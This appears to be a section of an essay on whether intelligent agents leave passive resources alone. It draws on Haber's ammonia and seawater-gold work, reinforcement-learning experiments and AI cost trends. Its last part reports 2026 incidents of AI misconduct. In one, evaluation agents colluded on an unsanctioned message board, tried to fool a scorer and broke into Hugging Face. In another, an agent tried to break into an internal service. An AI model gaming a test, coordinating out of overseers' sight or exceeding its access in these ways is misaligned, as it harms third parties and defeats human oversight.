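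The first ammonia plant, at Oppau on the Rhine, began production on 9 September 1913, making 3 to 5 tonnes a day. By 1917 it was making 60,000 tonnes a year. World production is now more than 160 million tonnes a year according to *Reaction Mechanisms, Kinetics, and Improved Catalysts for Ammonia Synthesis*, and about 180 million according to heise online. BASF says in *Fertilizer out of thin air* that its two plants at the original site produce over 2,000 tonnes a day, at least 400 times Oppau's initial output.

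#### Fertiliser and explosives

Ammonia is also a raw material for explosives, so a supporter of step 4, the claim that only antagonism justifies the cost of high intelligence, might say that war was the real reason for this effort. The dates count against the simplest version of that explanation. Crookes's warning was about fertiliser, and BASF began building the plant in 1911, taking on what it calls high business risks, and had it running eleven months before the war began. But the military use also mattered early on. Johnson notes that a country cut off from Chile would have been at an immediate disadvantage, because it would have lost a source of both explosives and fertiliser.

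The war had more influence on how fast production grew. In 1914 the British navy cut off nearly all shipments of South American nitrate to Germany, and the first large-scale use of Haber and Bosch's process was to make explosives. According to Johnson (2023), in *The Social Side of a Scientific Breakthrough*, the war made ammonia vital for both fighting and preventing hunger. Haber himself gave the war much of the credit. In a 1923 speech in Buenos Aires, reprinted in part in Kultur & Technik, he called war a great teacher because it demands achievements that people would not lightly risk in peacetime for economic reasons. Once they have the ability, he added, they find uses for it in peace. By his account, Germany was by then producing at least as much nitrogen as Chile, and German farmland was using almost all of it.

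Haber's speech is good evidence that an enemy can speed up work on a passive problem. It also shows that the explosives market shrank when the war ended, but the factories kept taking nitrogen from the air because farmers wanted it. A rival may also have helped earlier. In his preface to Johnson's book, the chemist Gerhard Ertl says that Haber would not have succeeded without his dispute with another chemist, Walther Nernst, over the ammonia reaction. Both men were thinking about how nitrogen and hydrogen behave, and having an opponent gave Haber more reason to get the answer right.

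Nitrogen also supports premise 2, that passive problems are soon solved well enough, although this one took more than a century. The industrial process has changed little since, and *Reaction Mechanisms, Kinetics, and Improved Catalysts for Ammonia Synthesis* describes progress as slow despite a great deal of later research. Researchers are still working on it, and the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports new findings on how the parts of the industrial catalyst interact. The process uses more than 2 per cent of the world's energy, so improving its efficiency by 1 per cent would save about one five-thousandth of all the energy people use. As with the power station, the scale makes even a small improvement worth a lot of thought.

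### Gold from seawater

After the First World War, the victors demanded reparations from Germany equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of gold, according to Kultur & Technik. Fritz Haber thought gold had few uses besides jewellery and dental fillings, but Germany had to pay in it. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had estimated in 1903 that the sea contained 8 billion tonnes of gold. If he was right, Germany could pay the whole sum with less than a hundred-thousandth of that gold, and no other country would have to give up any of its own.

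From 1922 to 1927, Haber and a team in Berlin tried to find out whether this was possible. Haber's co-worker Johannes Jaenicke headed the project, and Haber himself sailed to New York for it in 1923. Discover Magazine's *6 Times We Tried to Extract Gold from Seawater* says that they kept the purpose secret. The idea was less eccentric then than it sounds now. Soentgen writes that in Germany at the time, a Bavarian pharmacist named Franz Tausend was claiming that he could manufacture gold, and serious scientists were also trying to make it.

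Haber's measurements ended the project. *Gold In Sea Water*, a mining paper, gives his result as 4 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of gold per cubic metre, compared with Sonstadt's 1872 estimate of 65,000. Even Haber's figure now looks much too high. *Gold in seawater* (Koide, Hodge and colleagues, 1988) reports an average in the open Pacific of 29 picograms per litre, or 0.029 micrograms per cubic metre, about 140 times lower. The table shows how much seawater would contain enough gold for the reparations under each estimate. Arrhenius's concentration is his total divided by the volume of the ocean, about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres.

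| Estimate | Gold per cubic metre (micrograms) | Seawater containing 50,000 tonnes of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Sonstadt, 1872 | 65,000 | About 770 cubic kilometres |
| Arrhenius, 1903 | About 6,000 | About 8,300 cubic kilometres |
| Haber, 1920s | 4 | About 12.5 million cubic kilometres, or 1% of the ocean |
| Koide and colleagues, 1988 | 0.029 | More than the whole ocean |

If the Pacific figure holds elsewhere, Haber could have extracted every atom of gold from the sea and still not have paid the bill.

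The sea cannot resist extraction, and chemists can get gold out of it, but the gold is so dilute that Koide and colleagues had to concentrate it from their samples before they could measure it. *Gold In Sea Water* values the gold in a ton of seawater at 0.0004 cents, using Haber's figure for the concentration and a price of 35 dollars an ounce. Processing the million tons needed to get 4 dollars' worth would cost far more than the gold is worth. NOAA, the American government's ocean agency, says there is still no cost-effective method for extracting the gold.

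Haber's years of work were not necessarily a mistake, just as Ruth's survey of the east shaft was worthwhile even if it left her plans unchanged. The published estimates available to Haber were wrong by a factor of thousands or more, and the possible prize was 50,000 tonnes of gold, so he had good reason to measure before deciding. He thought hard about a passive resource, found that it wasn't worth taking and stopped. If Arrhenius had been right, Haber would have had reason to continue.

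### Why people leave some things alone

In the forum discussion about whether a superintelligence would want the atoms in human bodies, one reader pointed out that humans dominate the globe yet don't take everything apart for its materials. A commenter answered that people lack the means. They want the metals deep underground and in space but cannot yet get at them, and they want to destroy certain viruses but do not know how. The commenter added that people sometimes value a thing as it is. They protect some forests that they could turn into timber and farmland, because they find them beautiful or care about the environment.

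People leave gold in seawater for a third reason. They want it and know how to extract it, but they would lose money doing so. This reason overlaps with a lack of means, since the commenter could count the lack of a cheap method as one, but the two require different evidence. A lack of means is established by showing that nobody can extract the resource, whereas showing that it is not worth taking requires comparing the yield with the cost, as Haber did, and the answer can change with either.

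In 1900, the nitrogen in the air might have seemed as unlikely to be extracted as the gold, because the only industrial prospect was to pass electrical discharges through air, which took too much energy to be a good source of fertiliser. Bosch and Mittasch's 20,000 tests helped to lower the cost enough to make extraction worthwhile. But air contains plenty of nitrogen, whereas a better method for gold would still have to work on water that contains almost none.

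The cod moratorium suggests another reason to spare a resource: it may be worth more later. Canada had the ships and sonar to go on fishing in 1992, but it stopped so that the stock could recover. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* reports that the government brought back the commercial fishery in 2024, after 32 years, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, and raised this to 38,000 tonnes in 2025, which drew some criticism. The moratorium kept the cod for later use, and this depended on their ability to breed. Nobody would have the same reason to spare a seam of copper, although an owner might wait for a better price.

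The resource's lack of resistance is not among these reasons, which also differ in how long they last as people become more capable. Better technology removes the first, and it can remove the third if it lowers the cost of extraction faster than it improves the alternatives. A stock that people are allowing to recover is safe until it has recovered. Once a valuable resource has become cheap to take, only the wish to keep it as it is can protect it, and that wish belongs to whoever might take it or to people able to stop them.

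These cases have a selection problem. Historians write about cod and ammonia because people went after them, and even the failed attempt to extract gold is well documented largely because Haber was famous. Substances that nobody thought worth studying leave almost no record, including any that did not justify even the first unit of thinking. Three cases are enough to show that passivity does not reliably protect a valuable resource, but not how often people overlook one, and a list of famous industries would make human attention look more thorough than it is.

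A better test would start with a list of everything within reach, then record what people took and what they passed over. Researchers who follow foragers can come close to this, since they see which plants and animals people walk past. Nobody can draw up the list for a whole civilisation, because it would have to include resources whose uses nobody has thought of yet. In 1800, it would have been hard to know that air belonged on the list as a source of fertiliser.

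## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can control everything in an artificial agent's surroundings, including whether anything there adapts to defeat the agent. They can therefore test conclusion (a), that passive surroundings will not produce high intelligence, more directly than they can with evidence from animals or history. If (a) is right, agents that train against opponents should become much more capable than agents that train on fixed tasks. Researchers can also measure how much an artificial agent thinks and how much computation that takes, which helps test (b), that an intelligent agent will think little about passive things.

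### What an opponent can teach

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine a one-player version of Go in which the player has only black stones and tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

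Leibo and colleagues use the term *autocurriculum* for the series of challenges that such players set each other without a teacher. When an opponent changes strategy, the agent's old method stops working, so it has to try something new. An agent with a fixed task may instead stick with a mediocre method.

The Go example makes premise 2, that passive problems are soon solved well enough, look stronger than it is, because the solitaire puzzle is so easy. Leibo and colleagues accept that a lone learner's intelligence could keep rising if someone kept giving it more varied and complex environments. They object that building these takes a lot of labour, which they call the "problem problem". On this view, opponents are useful mainly because they supply new problems with little labour. The problems don't have to come from antagonism. Cooperation also creates them, and so did the early photosynthesising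 organisms that filled the air with oxygen, to which later life adapted.

Players can also keep adapting to each other without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps choosing rock will soon face paper, switch to scissors, then face rock, and so on. The same can happen in self-play, which means training an AI system against copies of itself, if the system forgets how to beat strategies it gave up long ago. Designers therefore usually make it play a varied set of its older versions as well as the newest. Premise 3, that an adaptive opponent keeps raising the amount of thinking required, holds for Go but not for rock-paper-scissors.

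#### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 per cent of each round while the hiders prepared. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

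The agents went through six strategies:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Ten million rounds later, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before they built.
5. After 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulation let agents push themselves along even while standing on a box they were holding.
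6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, and were surprised by the other two.

The boxes and ramps were passive, and the agents learned to use them because they had an opponent to beat, much as engineers developed sonar to detect submarines. But an opponent alone was not enough. When Baker and colleagues varied the surroundings less from round to round, fewer of the strategies appeared.

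The researchers also tested the agents separately on abilities such as keeping track of hidden objects, finding their way and building things. On several of these tests, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or did better than both agents that started from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring instead of competing. Baker and colleagues say the differences were "not drastic". The exploring agents had no demanding problem to solve, so the comparison cannot show whether agents would learn as much from a hard task without an opponent as from competing.

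### Language models that play themselves

More recently, researchers have tested whether opponents can improve systems that are already fairly capable. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, meaning that one side wins what the other loses. A single model played both sides, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and was rewarded only for the final result of the game.

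After 400 rounds of training, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
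| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised every average, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. For the two Qwen base models, though, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain. The models trained by imitation learned only from records of other contests and had no opponent to beat.

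To find out why games would help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics questions. Late in training, 72 per cent of the games contained case-by-case analysis, such as working out what happens if the player folds and then what happens if the player calls. This also appeared in 71 per cent of the mathematics answers, where it might mean trying each value of a variable in turn. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the mathematics answers.

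Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and mathematicians worked out how to play it perfectly long ago. It seems unlikely that such a simple game forced the model to keep inventing cleverer strategies, as the Go example would suggest. Practice may instead have made the model more likely to use reasoning methods it already had.

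#### Opponents that do not adapt

Liu and colleagues also trained models against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random and two commercial language models, from Mistral and Google. The model's performance collapsed against the random player. Against the language models, it improved at first and then levelled off. The version trained against Google's Gemini won none of its games early on, 37.5 per cent after 128 steps and 62.5 per cent after 384. The self-play version always won about half its games because its opponent was nearly a copy of itself. It also gained more on the reasoning tests.

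Liu and colleagues conclude that the models facing a fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses instead of learning to reason. That would be good evidence for premise 3 if self-play differed only in having an opponent that adapts, but a self-play opponent is also always about as good as the learner. Gemini, a fixed opponent, was far too strong at the beginning, and a model that loses every game learns little about which of its moves were better.

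A fair test would hold difficulty fixed relative to the learner's ability and vary only whether the task adapts to defeat the learner. One group of models could play a rival they beat half the time, while another worked on puzzles and solved half of them. The researchers would choose harder puzzles as the models improved to keep that rate steady. Neither *SPIRAL* nor the hide-and-seek study made this comparison, so their results could be due to well-chosen difficulty rather than antagonism.

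### Learning from an answer checker

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known example of the alternative. It learned to reason by trial and error on problems whose answers a fixed set of rules could check. Such a checker is passive, applying the same rules however much the model improves. Liu and colleagues nevertheless credit this method, which they associate with R1 and OpenAI's earlier o1, with dramatic improvements in reasoning. Like Leibo and colleagues, they object that people have to collect the problems and write the checks.

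The last row of the table shows a small model that learned from R1's worked answers. Before playing any games, it averaged 60.4, well above what any of the other four models reached after self-play. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 53 per cent, while the best of the other four scored 26 per cent after self-play. Playing the games then added only 1.4 points to its average.

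The comparison shows that a model can become good at mathematics without an opponent, although it was uncontrolled: the models had different starting points, and the small one learned from a much larger model. The small gain from self-play afterwards may reflect diminishing returns, or the games may have been too easy for this model to learn much from them.

Someone who accepts (a) could reply that all these models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If human intelligence came from struggles with rivals, R1 had already benefited from those struggles before it was trained with a checker. This objection is reasonable and applies equally to the models in *SPIRAL*, although González-Forero and Gardner's model of human evolution suggests that rivals explain little of the human brain's size. The hide-and-seek agents started without human writing, but they learned mostly about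 hiding and seeking.

An improved score also may not mean that the model learned anything new from the problems or the opponents. Liu and colleagues cite work by Shao and others on "spurious" rewards, which have little to do with whether an answer is right but may still help some models by encouraging habits they already had. Liu and colleagues regard their random opponent as a partial check on this possibility, since games against it gave somewhat random rewards and produced no improvement.

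### When planning does not help against an opponent

Even if opponents are not necessary for high intelligence, they might reliably make it worth having. In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) tested a similar idea with a simulated predator that hunted a single prey in a round arena with three obstacles. Both learned by trial and error, so the prey adapted to whichever predator it faced. The researchers set the predator's speed, range of vision and foresight by hand and compared the results.

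The researchers controlled foresight by changing how much a future reward counted during training. For the predator with the most foresight, a catch 50 steps away was worth about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one, and for the predator with medium foresight, it was worth less than 3 per cent as much. The table shows how many prey a predator of average speed caught in 10,000 steps.

| Range of vision | Low foresight | Medium foresight | High foresight |
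|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

Foresight doubled the catch of a predator that could see the whole arena, except where obstacles were in the way. It did not help a predator that could see only a short distance, and it made little or no difference to very fast or very slow ones. Pratt and colleagues suggest that the fastest predators could catch prey without planning, and that planning could not make up for the slowest predators' lack of speed.

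The researchers then subtracted energy for vision and foresight. When vision used little energy, the best predator had long vision and high foresight. When vision used a lot, the best predator had short vision and low foresight, even if foresight used no energy. This fits a theory that long-term planning evolved after animals moved from water, where they could not see far, onto land. If the results hold more widely, an adaptive opponent makes planning worth the energy only if the agent can also see enough to plan and move fast enough to carry out the plan.

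One of their tests separates acquiring an ability from using it. Predators trained with long vision still benefited from foresight when the researchers later restricted them to short vision, but predators trained with short vision from the start did not. Pratt and colleagues compare the first group to whales and dolphins, whose ancestors lived on land before returning to the sea.

The simulation provides less evidence about how much energy thinking actually uses. High foresight used no more computation than low foresight, so the energy subtracted for it was a number the researchers chose. The prey also moved in every version, so the results cannot show whether planning is more useful against an opponent than for finding passive food.

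### How much thought a passive problem gets

Competition does not always make an agent think more. In some *SPIRAL* runs, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, leaving bare answers such as "bet", and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. Liu and colleagues blame noisy rewards. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player has an advantage, so a model can win because it went first and be rewarded for a careless move. When they measured each result against the average for that game and side, the models kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters and their average rose to 47 per cent. The models faced an opponent in both cases, and how much they reasoned depended on how training assigned credit.

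Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested five AI models on problems that were passive and extremely hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe giving the models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Bloom picked them for interest and difficulty, and all were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, which ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

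Only GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled any of the 68 conjectures. It settled two, at costs of $218 and $247. Its whole run would have cost roughly $20,000 at the official limits, so the successful attempts account for only about 2 per cent of the money. Nearly all the rest would have gone on conjectures that the model could not settle, although a conjecture does not fight back.

The researchers then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These were less systematic, but they show how the expense varied with difficulty.

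| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

The model spent less on the two conjectures it could always settle than on the three it settled only sometimes. This is what (b) predicts for easier passive problems. It does not support (c), because the model settled the easier conjectures every time. Luck also mattered a good deal, as one solution to conjecture 74 cost nearly six times as much as another.

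The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total and settled five conjectures. The first two cost about $10,000 each, and the other three about $67,000 each. Some of the later money was spent solving the same conjectures again, which exaggerates the difference. But a total of 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. Returns diminished here because the mathematics was difficult.

These figures also include more than the cost of finding a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove established results that the Lean library lacked.

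#### Who decides how much to spend

GPT-6 Astra did not set its own budget of $300 for each of these conjectures, but it could see how much remained on a display. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the display used those of an older model. These were about half as high, so $300 of actual spending appeared as about $160. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the model paced its work by the display, and the attempts that reached the limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. They later corrected the results by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices.

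The model could not use any money it saved, so it faced no opportunity cost. Ruth would also go on studying her copper seam if she had no digging to do and someone else were paying. Epoch AI bore the opportunity cost because it could have spent the $220,000 on other research. The trial is therefore evidence that *people* thought a problem that cannot respond was worth that much, and only weak evidence about what an AI system would choose to think about.

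Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A conjecture does not change when an agent gives up on it after spending $300, so a more capable agent with a larger budget can attempt the same problem.

That autumn, the AI company Anthropic asked a version of its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The model failed to prove it but found a related result along the way. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subordinate agents, and produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write.

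Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof he had found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to check, and reports that the organisation behind Lean has "full confidence" in it. The hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years only because it was hard, so "soon solved" is a poor description of at least some passive problems.

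OpenAI used far more computation on a group of problems that included a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It reported that its agents resolved the question about 88 hours after the first of them started. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's figure of about 300 billion tokens for all the problems the agents attempted, and calculates that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The agents used about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at that price, though OpenAI's own costs may well have been lower.

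OpenAI says it began the effort after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Alpöge at Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. As with Haber and Nernst, competition between people seems to have made a passive problem more urgent, but it did not make the equations that OpenAI's agents had to solve any harder.

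## What AI systems in use cost and what they spend effort on

The argument about the cost of intelligence depends on thinking staying expensive, because the cheaper it gets, the fewer resources an agent has reason to leave alone. Animals and people give only indirect evidence of what thinking costs, but AI companies publish prices for it. Researchers can track how those prices change, though the size of the change depends on what the buyer is paying for.

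### Tokens, scores and completed tasks

AI companies usually charge by the token. They have one price for text the model reads, a lower one for text it has read before and kept in a cache, and a higher one for text it writes, including its reasoning. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down what agents spent on fixing software bugs, at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. When the agents used little thinking effort, the text they wrote made up 3.6 per cent of their tokens but 53.6 per cent of the bill. Cached text made up about 90 per cent of the tokens and 27 per cent of the bill.

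*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that which of two tasks costs more can depend on token prices. Suppose that searching old contracts takes 10 million tokens of reading and 1 million of writing, while drafting a new contract takes 2 million of reading and 3 million of writing. If reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5, the search costs $15 and the draft costs $17. If the price of writing falls to $2, the search costs $12 and the draft costs $8.

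The price of a benchmark score is what a buyer would pay to run the whole benchmark on a model that reaches that score. It accounts for how many tokens the model uses, which matters because a model with cheap tokens may use far more of them.

The price of a completed task is harder to measure, because some attempts fail. *WorkFactory* (2026) averages the cost of the attempts that ran without a technical error, and leaves out tasks on which none did. But an attempt that runs without an error can still produce a wrong result. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents given only the original report of one bug fixed it 47 per cent of the time with low thinking effort and 99 per cent with high effort. An agent that kept trying at low effort would need about 2.1 attempts, on average, for each success. Low effort would save money only if an attempt cost less than about 47 per cent of the price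 of a high-effort attempt, and only if someone could tell which attempts had failed. On three of the other four bugs, the agents nearly always succeeded at every setting, so more thinking could help little, as premise 2 predicts.

### How fast the prices are falling

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared what different models cost to reach the same score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Among the models that gave the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. On a test of science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

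Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can be true. If the price of thinking falls tenfold, but scoring one per cent higher takes a hundred times as much thinking, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

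*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall of about 40 per cent a year in the list price of a token from a model of fixed capability between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the decline came from new models launched at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. Half of the decline occurred in two months, and Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. The estimate also depends on which tests are used to measure capability, since some models may have seen the questions during training. Zhu's alternative calculations give falls of 29 to 59 per cent a year.

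Task prices need not follow token prices, because a newer model may generate more tokens to do the same job. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew an earlier result because the data could not support it. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Two versions of the calculation showed the price per task rising and a third showed it falling, but each had a margin of error wide enough to include the opposite result.

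The table shows these estimates on a common scale. The margins are 95 per cent intervals for Zhu's figures and 90 per cent intervals for those of Gundlach and colleagues.

| Item that costs $100 | Price a year later | Margin of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a model already on sale | $93 | | Zhu |
| Tokens from a model of fixed capability | $60 | $41 to $90 | Zhu |
| A given score on science questions | $19 | $9 to $41 | Gundlach and colleagues |
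| A given score on competition mathematics | $9 | $4 to $19 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A given score on fixing software bugs | $21 | $3 to $147 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Completed tasks at fixed capability, from April 2025 | $136 | $54 to $426 | Zhu |
| Running the best model of the day on a test | $300 to $1,800 | | Gundlach and colleagues |

Zhu reports a more recent estimate, by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which is close to the steepest falls in the table. They used the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each date. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test the estimate. Much of the disagreement arises because Zhu averages over the whole market, while the steeper estimates track the cheapest option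 available.

A passive problem gets no harder, so the relevant price is that of a fixed level of ability. If a model is able enough to plan the mining of Ruth's copper seam, then at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the same plan would cost a tenth as much after 12 to 17 months. Tom's rival can buy the newest model, so Tom may have to buy it too, and the newest models have been getting more expensive to run. If these trends continue, planning a mine will become cheap much faster than keeping up with a well-funded opponent. The trends may not continue, since Zhu's figures for early 2026 are flat.

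The price of thinking can fall without any saving in energy or chips. A company may charge less because it has a new competitor, and Zhu warns that subsidies may keep prices far from costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, because sellers have little room to mark up their price. The price of reaching a given score on the science and mathematics tests still fell more than fourfold a year. They attribute about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware.

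### Copies, chips and electricity

Training a model is a fixed cost, and a company can copy the trained model as often as it likes. If training costs $1 billion, that comes to $1,000 per task over a million tasks, or 10 cents per task over 10 billion. Animals cannot copy a trained brain, so every guppy has to grow its own.

A single contest, or a single passive problem that is valuable enough, may justify training a model. Copies of that model can then work on thousands of small problems that would never have justified the training. Training also gets cheaper for later developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for this. Better algorithms get more performance from the same computation, and better hardware provides more computation for the same money.

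Every copy of an AI system needs chips and electricity, which have other uses. A company that runs a thousand agents on a mining plan gives up whatever the same chips could have earned from other customers. Cheaper tokens do not remove this opportunity cost, because buyers may use more of them. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the typical cost of running a test stayed level or rose even as the price of reaching a given score fell. They attribute this to demand for larger models and longer reasoning. If people keep finding better uses for the chips, some low-value problems will remain unsolved, whether or not anything resists.

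### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Prices show what an agent could afford to think about. One of the best-documented cases of what agents actually spend effort on is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting a particular weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off certain safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

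The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the weakness that the agents had to use. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and about 1,200 agents ended up using an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

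Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They held off submitting these answers because they believed an automated scorer would check how they got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received perfect scores. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

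That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs of the test. About 700 agents joined the intrusion, which compromised parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the models had been looking for answers to the test. METR later concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or wanted shared infrastructure and credentials.

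The agents put a lot of effort into this. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at an average of 2 million tokens each, the transcripts would total 2.6 billion.

#### What kind of target it was

Hugging Face had no part in the test and had done nothing to oppose the agents, but they went there because it might hold something useful. This counts against conclusion (c), which suggests that capable agents leave alone whatever does not oppose them. METR reports that one of the main organisers seems to have lost interest once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test, although it may just have run out of budget.

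But Hugging Face had defences and staff who could respond. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and notified law enforcement. On 13 July it locked out the agents that were still active. The agents therefore used some of their thinking to get past defences, so the case cannot show how much they would have devoted to something as passive as ore.

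The scorer is even harder to classify. It applies fixed rules and does not adapt, and the rule that worried the agents most was not in use. They still spent days of work preparing for that rule after they had the answers. Their mistaken belief about a fixed obstacle thus had much the same effect as the adaptive opponent in premise 3.

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, although not Hugging Face, so it is unsurprising that they looked for weaknesses in other systems. But an earlier episode suggests that a hacking task was not essential. OpenAI says that in May an agent was given a task with no opponent, which was to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. The agent reasoned for an extended period and then tried to break into an internal service to reach the files.

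### Who pays for the thinking

OpenAI paid for the agents' computation and set each agent's budget, and some budgets were large enough to last for days. The agents still treated their remaining budget as scarce. The agent that started the message board handed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget. When an experiment might make the participating agent fail its own task, others recruited agents that had little budget left. An agent that is about to run out has little else to do with its last tokens, so it gives up little by using them on an experiment.

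A budget of this kind, like the one in Epoch AI's trial with the Erdős conjectures, limits how long an agent can think but gives it no reason to leave any of the budget unused. If the agent in the worked example had 200 units of thinking that it could use for nothing else, it would use them all on the easy passive resource instead of stopping at 46, even though the last 154 would bring in less than 10 more of a prize worth 1,000. Someone other than the agent would pay for that extra thinking.

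Developers can train an agent to economise by subtracting a small penalty from its reward for every token it uses, so that it learns to stop when further thinking is unlikely to help. The agent doesn't need to know what its computation costs, just as animals evolved to economise on brain energy without knowing how much they use. Developers choose the size of the penalty, and it may not match the real cost. If it is too high, the agent will stop too early, which on a bug like the one above could mean failing half the time. A penalty on tokens would also leave out the harm to Hugging Face, because that harm doesn't add to OpenAI's electricity bill.

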